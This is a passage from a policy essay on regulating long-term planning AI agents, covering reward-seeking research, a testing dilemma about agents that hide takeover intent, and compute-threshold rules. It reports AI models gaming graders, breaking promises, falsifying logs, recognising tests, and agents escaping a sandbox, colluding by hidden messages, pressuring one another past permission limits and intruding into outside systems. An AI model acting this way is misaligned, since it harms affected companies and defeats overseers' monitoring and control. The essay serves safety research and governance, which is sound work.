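The two arguments are partly about different kinds of system. Turner later added a note to his essay, explaining that it was about methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly from reward, without planning in a learned model of the world. Cohen's idealised agent predicts its future reward and picks actions to maximise it. The practical question is which kind of system a frontier model comes to resemble after a great deal of RL.

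Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, has since distinguished reward optimisation, in which an AI pursues the reward signal for its own sake, from specification gaming, in which it finds an unintended way to score well. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test is gaming the specification. He accepts that models often do this, but says he never denied it. As evidence on reward tampering, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000. Bengio and colleagues cite the same experiment as a warning, because Claude attempted the tampering at all.

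Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. He had assumed that a system would have learned nothing about reward early in RL, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward before RL begins.

*Physics of RL*, a post built around a toy mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The intuition is that a habit of working out what the grader will reward earns reward in every task, whereas a habit of putting away trash earns it in only one. In the model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training was diverse enough.

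Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, looked for the effect in a real training run (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). A model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

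The researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from the RL run that built up its capabilities before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. Each percentage below comes from about 300 trials.

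| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader "rewards completion" | Broke promise when grader "rewards honesty" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

The team also ran a broader experiment on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training. The results changed much less when the documents set users against company leadership, or either against the law, which makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and mixed on others, and the team couldn't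 exclude every way in which the documents might have favoured one side. To check the method, the team trained three other models to please a known party, and the method mostly identified the right party.

These results support the assumption that an agent won't rule out a gap between its reward and what its developers want. The late version of o3 acted as though the two were separate and often favored the grader. But it broke a promise to finish a task, which falls far short of seizing control of the grader, and the experiment didn't measure how far ahead the model was planning. The result also wouldn't satisfy Turner. He would concede if ordinary RL produced a system that tried to influence the reward signal itself and that, more than 70% of the time in varied settings, chose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward.

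### The testing dilemma

A government would struggle to test whether a finished agent would take over if it could. If the test offers a real opportunity and the agent takes it, the test has caused a takeover. If the opportunity is staged and the agent recognises this, the agent has a strong reason to behave well, because only agents that pass will be released into the real world.

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that tricking agents would work for a while. Years of success and hundreds of papers could show that a method worked on the most advanced agents of the day, but he said this evidence would not be relevant to the first agent that could tell it was in a test.

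That claim is too strong if applied to all tests, because a test can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a safe agent always passes, and a dangerous agent passes only if it recognises the test. If dangerous agents recognise the test 20% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 17%. If they recognise it 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 47%. Repeating the test helps little if the agent recognises every version from the same clues.

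A failure, by contrast, shows that an agent is dangerous no matter how often agents recognize tests, because safe agents never fail in this example. Tests can therefore still catch many dangerous agents. But as agents recognize tests more often, passing becomes weaker evidence of safety, which a company would need to show before releasing an agent.

Models have begun to recognise tests. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), studied the same o3 training run. At the start of the run, the model wrote in 2% of its attempts at alignment tests that its alignment might be under test. By the end, it did so in 20.6% of attempts, although nobody had trained it on such tests. These figures count only what the model wrote in its reasoning.

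Recognising a test did not make the model behave. In one task that tempted it to falsify logs, the late training version misbehaved in 95.2% of attempts and reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 54.9%. After further training, the released o3 misbehaved in 0.7% of attempts and wrote such reasoning in only 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing its reasoning about oversight. In another task, where a high score would supposedly block the model's release, the released version reasoned about oversight more than twice as often as the late training version and misbehaved in 10.8% of attempts, up from 1.7%.

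Better simulations might escape the dilemma. The method that Højmark and colleagues used has an advantage here because the false belief comes from training, so the examiners don't have to describe the temptation in a prompt that the model might see through. This matters because in some of their other examples, models treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and answered accordingly. When they scanned the results of their main experiments, they found no clear case of a model doubting its implanted beliefs. But a more capable agent might doubt them, and its behavior on a coding task is weak evidence of what it would do with a chance to take over.

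Researchers can also look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's findings from two models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, even though neither the prompt nor the model's own writing had mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

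An examiner who could do this reliably wouldn't need to offer an agent any opportunity, real or staged, so the dilemma would not apply. But it is hard to know what to look for. Researchers can check a detector of grader awareness against many models that openly write about graders, but they have no model known to be waiting for a chance to take over on which to test a detector of that intention. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that if developers train a model against such a detector, the model may only learn to avoid detection.

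Developers can also release an agent gradually and watch it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that the usual tests had missed. Once, a user told it to post its results only to Slack, but the task's public instructions asked for them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a way past its restrictions, found one and posted the results publicly.

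OpenAI paused the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. This approach is a real alternative to a ban, and it improved the model. But it works only if people can recover from the first serious failure, and Cohen is concerned about agents whose first serious failure would be final.

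### What agents did in 2026

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its investigators connected other OpenAI agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, with weaker safeguards than it uses for public products. The agents got out of their restricted environment, reached the internet, and broke into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

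The agents were trying to pass the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. They shared discoveries and divided up the work. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One agent recognised that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face and paused, until another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

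Many of the agents already had the answers they needed but continued the intrusion for days. They had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had found the answers in the intended way. OpenAI's own version of the grader made no such check, so the extra intrusion gained them nothing.

The incident supports some of the assumptions better than others. The agents formed poor hypotheses about where their reward came from and acted on them at length. The incident also showed that a test can accidentally give agents a real opportunity, which is the danger Cohen described. But the agents were trying to obtain answers, which in Turner's terms is specification gaming. OpenAI does not report that they tried to secure their reward permanently or to stop people from ever shutting them down.

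They also behaved less cautiously than Cohen's theory predicts. He told Hear This Idea that an agent too weak to take over would probably avoid doing anything that looked bad, because people would shut it off. These agents did many such things, and people shut them off. This is encouraging because it means that warnings can come before a catastrophe. But the harm came from agents whose assigned goal was to pass a single test, and a law that covered only agents with distant goals might have missed them.

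Someone also has to act on the warning. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was and let the tests resume. A security alert on 19 July led to the discovery, nearly ten weeks after the first unauthorised message. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and acted deceptively. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught every case in the catalogue, if someone had applied it.

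People outside a company may learn of such events late or by chance. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published a report on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

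## How "dangerously capable" would be judged: from capabilities to a compute threshold

If an agent may behave well in a test and badly afterwards, a government can't learn how dangerous it is by watching it. Under the 2024 proposal, regulators would therefore judge an agent by the resources used to train it. Under the rule, which Osogami quotes, a system is "dangerously capable" if those resources were enough for it "to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". Because of the word "potentially", a regulator would only have to show that enough resources went into the agent that it might escape human control, not that it can. Osogami adds that training compute is the only specific criterion the proposal offers for deciding what is enough.

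### From a list of abilities to a number

In the method Cohen described to the Center for AI Policy, researchers would first list the abilities that would let an agent escape human control and take over infrastructure. They would then estimate what resources and kind of training could produce an agent with those abilities. Finally, the law would forbid building a long-term planning agent with so much compute that nobody could rule out those abilities.

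The list might include deceiving people, disabling an off-switch and running on computers that the developer doesn't control. One of these abilities alone would rarely make an agent dangerous. People can easily switch off an agent that lies well but can't break into a computer, and an agent that hacks well but can't hide its activity may quickly lose its access. The estimate therefore has to be for a combination of abilities.

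How much compute a dangerous agent needs also depends on its surroundings. Cohen said that people might build a world in which escaping control takes more intelligence, or "sleepwalk" into one where systems barely smarter than people can escape. Even without further advances in AI research, better computer security would raise the amount of compute needed, and handing more infrastructure to AI systems would lower it.

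The compute threshold has to be based on the training method that reaches the dangerous capabilities with the least compute. Suppose a developer could reach them with 10²⁸ FLOP of ordinary training, or with 10²⁶ FLOP if a large part of it went to reinforcement learning (RL). A threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would miss every developer who used the second method. This is why Cohen mentions the kind of training as well as the resources.

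If an agent displays an ability, the compute that agent used is an upper bound on the least compute that can produce the ability. In an early example, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and judged it plausible that agents there were both able and inclined to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any person knowing about it. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going once people try to stop it. But the finding suggests that some abilities on the list need no more compute than these companies were already using.

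The estimate is harder to narrow from below. Even if no model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP has ever shown an ability, a regulator has evidence only about the algorithms people have tried so far, and somebody may find a better one next year.

In 2024, Cohen guessed that the exponent would be in the twenties, and then perhaps in the thirties. Taken literally, that range runs from 10²⁰ to nearly 10⁴⁰ FLOP. The original GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is already in the lower part of it. Training runs might soon reach even a threshold of 10³⁰ FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the trend, it will pass 10³⁰ FLOP in early 2030.

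### False alarms, misses and the burden of proof

A line can go wrong by covering a harmless system, which is a false alarm, or by leaving out a dangerous one, which is a miss. Let p be the probability that a particular system is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Covering the system is worth it when

p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which is the same as p > F/(F + M). If a miss is a thousand times as costly as a false alarm, the rule should cover any system with at least a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If a miss is only ten times as costly, the chance has to exceed 9%.

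A false alarm does much less harm under a reporting duty than under a ban. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) expects little worse than some unintended paperwork from a reporting duty. Heim and Koessler (2024) conclude in *Training Compute Thresholds* that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. A legislature could therefore require reports from one level of compute and apply the ban only from a much higher one.

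*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is how the 2024 proposal would use it. Heim and Koessler likewise want compute to identify the models that deserve attention, and tests of each model's abilities to determine what its developer must do. But Cohen and colleagues think testing will fail for the agents that matter most. If they are right, a government must either ban agents based on a crude measure or let developers build them; otherwise, compute should only be the first filter. A reporting duty works in either case because a false alarm does little harm.

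Cohen's wording also puts the burden of proof on the developer, since any doubt about what an amount of compute can produce counts in favour of the ban. The European Union's AI Act has a milder version. According to Heim and Koessler, a company whose model passes the compute threshold can still try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

It isn't obvious what would count as such a showing for a long-term planning agent. Reassuring test results would be weak evidence. Heim and Koessler note that it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability, and that developers or deceptive models may deliberately hide abilities during testing (sandbagging). Facts about how the system works would be more convincing. A chess engine trained with 10²⁷ FLOP can still only move chess pieces, and an inspector can confirm this without relying on its behaviour.

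### Why regulators count training compute

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Hadfield and Bengio, argues that computing power is the easiest of these to govern. Datasets, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Very few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them.

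Timing matters even more for the 2024 proposal. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, from the planned sizes of the model and its training data. Heim and Koessler note that companies already do this to plan their budgets. A cloud company can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), laws rely on training compute, despite reasonable criticism, mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance.

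A compute threshold also spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, a 10²⁵ FLOP training run costs about $7 million and a 10²⁶ FLOP run about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments.

The link between compute and danger is much looser. As Heim and Koessler describe it, more compute tends to lower a model's loss (its average prediction error), lower loss tends to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk. Each step adds uncertainty. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.9, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9³, or about 0.73. The real figures are unknown, and the last link is probably the weakest, because risk also depends on who uses a model and how well society defends itself.

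The rule of thumb of 6 × weights × tokens puts the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵. The rule-of-thumb figure is 3.6 times a 10²⁵ threshold and 36% of a 10²⁶ threshold.

An inspector can check such a figure from the number of chips used and how long they ran. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second, does 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Llama's total comes to about 190,000 chip-weeks, or ten weeks on 19,000 chips. In practice it would take longer, because chips never reach full speed for a whole run. If a developer reported a tenth of the true compute, the cloud company's records would show far more chip-hours than the reported figure could explain.

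People outside the company usually have neither set of numbers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. When those are missing, Epoch AI often infers training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it thinks were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, though it can't confidently rule out that they used more. A government that wants to know which models have exceeded a compute threshold will have to ask the developers.

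### The case against compute thresholds

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab Cohere For AI when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In it, she calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number. Researchers can't justify the choice either, because they have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

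That criticism applies to the central step of Cohen's method, estimating how much compute each dangerous ability requires. Cohen would presumably agree that nobody can do this precisely, but he thinks uncertainty about where danger begins is a reason to set the threshold low.

Hooker's main evidence is the progress of small models. On a public leaderboard, the best scores from models with fewer than 13 billion weights rose from an average of 38.6% to 77.2% in two years. Aya 23 8B, a model from her own lab, has 4.5% as many weights as the older BLOOM 176B but easily beats it.

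These comparisons are less damaging than they look, because they measure a model's size rather than the compute used to train it. Epoch AI puts the training compute for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, at 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule of thumb implies that Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight, compared with 37 per weight for Llama 3.1 405B. Small models have improved partly because developers now train them on far more data, which takes more compute. Hooker shows convincingly that good models have got smaller. The compute needed for a given ability has probably fallen as well, but by less than her figures suggest.

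Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the purpose of compute thresholds, which is to serve as a first filter. Such a filter can be crude if a better test follows it. This is a fair defence of a reporting duty, but it doesn't justify the ban, for the reasons already given.

Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically, such as a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with several measures of performance. A percentile would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it would define "dangerously capable" poorly because danger doesn't depend on rank, and an agent that could escape human control in 2027 would not become safe in 2029 just because larger agents had pushed it out of the top tenth.

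Measures of performance are closer to what a regulator cares about, but experts disagree about those too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had access to extensive internal data that most regulators would not have.

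### How a capable model can stay below the line

A developer can make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute, most commonly by finding a better algorithm. Researchers describe this gain in terms of effective compute, the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. Suppose algorithms have become nine times as efficient since a legislature set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then perform like an older model trained with 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only the older model would exceed the threshold.

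A law could use effective compute as its measure, but Heim and Koessler advise against it for now. The result depends on which performance test the regulator chooses, there is no agreed way to calculate it, and the developer can calculate it only after training.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only a model's first broad round of training, partly because later rounds usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of among large models. They also saw no established scaling law for post-training compute, and thought it impractical for everyone who adapts a model to recount and report. Two years later, developers have scaled up RL so much that the 1% figure is out of date. If a company spends 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the first round and another 5 × 10²⁵ on RL, the total exceeds a 10²⁶ threshold, but the model falls below it on Heim and Koessler's count, which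 leaves out the RL.

The case for counting RL is stronger for long-term planning agents, because RL is the stage at which a model learns to pursue a goal. Heim and Koessler's practical worry is still reasonable, since thousands of people make small changes to open-weight models. A law could address most of that worry by counting post-training compute only when a single developer uses a large amount of it.

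OpenAI's models show how much a developer can gain without a much larger first round of training. Each GPT release up to GPT-4 was roughly a hundred times larger than earlier versions, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP in its first round to continue it. GPT-4.5, which came before GPT-5, was disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

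Heim and Koessler cite estimates that cheap enhancements can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A fivefold gain would make Llama 3.1 405B perform like a model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Koessler suggest that a regulator allow for future enhancements by setting the compute threshold about ten times lower than it otherwise would. In 2024, they doubted that such enhancements would improve a model as much as several generations of scaling.

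A developer can also use more compute when it runs the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold might become as powerful as those above it if it uses enough compute on each task. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might not be able to make good use of most of it, and getting past that limit takes substantial research. But the paper reproduces a test in which performance kept rising as compute grew 10,000-fold.

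Adding the inference compute for a single task to the total would barely change it. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, or 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. If the model worked through 100 million tokens on one problem, it would use 8.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two millionths of its training compute. Adding the inference compute for every user's tasks would make the total reflect the model's popularity. After 45 trillion tokens, inference compute would equal training compute, even if every user had only asked for recipes.

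A separate limit on inference compute per task would make more sense, but it would depend on how someone uses the model, which the developer of an open-weight model can't control. Osogami also doubts such a limit because researchers know much less about how abilities grow with inference compute than with training compute, and the relationship varies with the method and the difficulty of the task. Osogami adds that several groups could run the same agent on the same problem without knowing about each other. If the agent's search is partly random, each extra group raises the chance that one copy finds a dangerous shortcut, even though no single group has used much compute.

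In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student gets some of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for V3, but that figure didn't include the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model V3 had learned from.

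The obvious remedy is to add the teacher's compute to the student's, but this is hard to apply to V3 and R1 because each model contributed to the other. A regulator couldn't give either one a sensible total of its own and would have to count the whole family once. Epoch AI already counts the two as a single model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3.

### What to include in the count

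Casper and colleagues propose that a developer count all the compute it spends on a project, including compute for teacher models, the creation of training data, and discarded versions. They criticise the guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for counting only the model's end-to-end training and leaving out repeated calculations and discarded branches. They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that safety work never pushes a developer over the threshold.

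The choice can decide whether a company has to report. The table shows an invented project.

| Work | FLOP | Heim and Koessler | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First broad round of training | 4 × 10²⁵ | counted | counted |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁵ | left out | counted |
| Teacher model | 3 × 10²⁵ | left out | counted |
| Discarded versions | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | left out | counted |
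| Generating training data | 0.5 × 10²⁵ | left out | counted |
| Training only for safety | 0.1 × 10²⁵ | left out | left out |
| **Total** | | **4 × 10²⁵** | **1.1 × 10²⁶** |

With a 10²⁶ line, the company has plenty of room on one method and is over the limit on the other.

The broad count is harder to game but is not always a better guide to capability. If two companies built identical models, one on its first run and the other after five failed runs, the second would have the higher total even though its model was no more dangerous. A company with the resources for five failed runs is probably worth knowing about anyway, so this hardly matters for a reporting duty, but it would make the broad count harder to defend in a ban.

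Casper and colleagues would also exempt anything that a developer downloads for free. They argue that open models often have poor records of how they were made and are already available to everyone. A company could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-finished model, downloading it again and starting the count from zero. To prevent this, they suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example within six months before the new project began.

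The exemption would be a mistake under the 2024 proposal even without the loophole. If a start-up downloads Llama 3.1 405B and trains it to pursue long-term goals, the resulting agent has taken at least 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and its capabilities don't depend on who paid for that compute. Casper and colleagues accept that regulators may want to treat further training of an already powerful model differently. A definition of "dangerously capable" must do so, by including the compute used in the model's original training. The start-up's own spending is relevant to cost, which is a separate question.

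In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so the estimate of training compute depends on which weights are counted. Suppose a model has a trillion weights but uses 50 billion for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the weights in use and 1.2 × 10²⁶ with all of them. The lower figure is the work the chips actually do. Hooker found that the laws didn't say how to treat such models, and recommends counting the training of every expert. She raises a similar question about systems that combine several separately trained models, where each model might be under the threshold while the whole system is over it.

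A developer might also split one training run among several data centres. In discussing limits on how many chips can work together, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that regulators may struggle to detect evasion unless they can link and audit compute across time and across clusters.

Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates rather than precise totals, as financial accounting does, and require an itemised report that explains each estimate and exemption. They also recommend a separate threshold for cost, because a company that buys answers from someone else's model knows what it paid but may not know how much compute produced them. A company that generates its own training data may use a lot of compute while spending little money.

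### How quickly a fixed line ages

According to Heim and Koessler, nobody had officially reported a model over 10²⁶ FLOP as of July 2024, and only a few models available in the EU were over 10²⁵. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models over 10²⁵. It put two of them over 10²⁶: Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Experts had trouble keeping up with this growth. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025) described 10²⁶ as above the frontier, though xAI had released Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 times that amount, a month earlier.

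Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models over 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 81 models over 10²⁶ and 165 over 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. These counts exclude most fine-tuned variants or depend on what counts as a separate model, so a law that treated every variant as a new model would cover many more.

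The growth may be slower than these forecasts assume. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power used to train notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and reports that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Slower growth would only modestly delay how soon training runs outgrow a fixed threshold. If a legislature sets the threshold at the size of the largest current run, the largest run will be ten times the threshold within 18 months at Epoch AI's rate, or 23 months at Stanford HAI's.

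A fixed compute threshold covers more and more models that have become ordinary, while better algorithms let more of the dangerous models fall below it. The table below shows how fast this could happen if a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP when the law passes and the compute needed then falls by two-thirds each year, a rate chosen for illustration. The costs start from Heim and Koessler's $70 million and use their estimate that chips' computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years.

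| Years after the law passes | Compute needed for the ability | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $70 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $17 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $4 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $1 million |

After a year, a developer could build the agent with a third of the compute that would require reporting. After three years, the compute needed would also be below the EU's lower threshold, and a small company could afford to build the agent.

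Progress may now be faster than that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. A small team spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research, using internal data on released and unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, and the uncertainty range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

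*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

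If faster growth in compute doesn't explain the speedup, models must be gaining more ability from each unit of compute. Suppose that half of the earlier progress came from more compute and half from better methods, so that each contributed 0.5 to a total pace of 1. If the total has risen to 2 and compute still contributes 0.5, better methods now contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If those methods used to cut the compute needed for an ability to a third each year, they now cut it to a twenty-seventh (3³), and the three years in the table shrink to one. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, better methods contribute 0.9, and the compute needed falls about sevenfold a year. This calculation is rough, because the even split is a guess and METR mostly measured tasks with clear answers. Still, efficiency gains have clearly sped up, so a regulator who extrapolated from those before late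 2025 would probably set the threshold too high.

Heim and Koessler say better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold. They also give reasons to raise it: models above it might turn out to be harmless, society's defences might improve, or so many small companies might cross it that neither they nor the regulator could cope. Only some of these reasons bear on whether an agent is dangerously capable. Cheaper training brings more small companies over the threshold without making their agents safer. A regulator who raised the threshold to spare them would be accepting more risk to reduce the workload, and would need to say so.

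Casper and colleagues recommend updating thresholds and accounting rules every three or six months. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, a six-month-old threshold is too high by a factor of 1.7, which is less than the average error in Epoch AI's estimates from test scores. If it falls 27-fold, the threshold is too high by a factor of 5, and the regulator would have to update it every three months to keep the error near a factor of 2. A legislature can't pass amendments that often, so it would have to write the definition of "dangerously capable" into the statute and let an agency set the number.

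## What "cheaply" means: resources that are one step from a dangerous agent

Once an agency has decided how much compute makes a long-term planning agent (LTPA) dangerously capable, a company can work out how much more it would have to spend to build one. This further cost is much lower for a company that already has a powerful base model (a model that has completed only its first broad round of training) than for a company starting from nothing.

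Read literally, the controls that Cohen and colleagues propose could cover even electricity, which brings nobody much closer to having a dangerous agent. Covering only resources that could produce such an agent at limited further cost excludes electricity and similar resources, but keeps those that do bring their holder much closer to one.

### Why finished agents are too late to report

Under a ban, a duty to report only finished agents would produce almost no reports, because a company that obeyed the ban would have no agent to report and one that broke it would have to report its own violation. A report might also arrive after the agent had escaped human control.

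The last stage of training can be short, too. If it takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP per second can finish it in five weeks, and a hundred thousand in under four days. A company may keep a base model for months before training it further, so a report about the base model gives a government more time to react.

### Choosing a yardstick

Suppose a dangerously capable LTPA takes a total of 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to build (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one). Company A has a base model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and needs another 0.3 × 10²⁶, or 9% of the total, to finish the agent. Company B has a weaker base model and needs another 1.2 × 10²⁶, or 36%. If the law covers any resource whose holder needs at most 10% of the total to finish the agent, Company A must report its model and Company B need not.

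Suppose researchers keep finding better ways to turn base models into agents, so the compute Company B needs halves every year. That compute falls to 18% of the original total after one year and 9% after two. Company B then has to report, although it has done nothing with its model.

The same discoveries might also make it cheaper to build the agent from scratch. If that total cost also halves every year, Company B's share of it stays the same.

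| Years | Compute Company B still needs | Share of the original total | Current total | Share of the current total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 36% | 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 36% |
| 1 | 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 18% | 1.65 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 36% |
| 2 | 0.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9% | 0.83 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 36% |

The law therefore has to state which total it uses. The current total is a poor choice, because a share of it measures how much work the base model saves, not how easy the agent is to build. After ten years of halving, Company B would need 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $80,000 at the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used. But its share would still be 36%, so it wouldn't have to report.

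The original total avoids that problem, but a ceiling in money is easier to justify because it relates directly to who could afford the last step. At the same rental prices, Company A needs about $21 million and Company B about $84 million. With a ceiling of $50 million, Company B would have to report after one year, when its further cost had fallen to $42 million. It might not notice that other people's research had brought its cost under the ceiling, so an agency would have to regularly publish estimates of how much compute each class of base model still needs.

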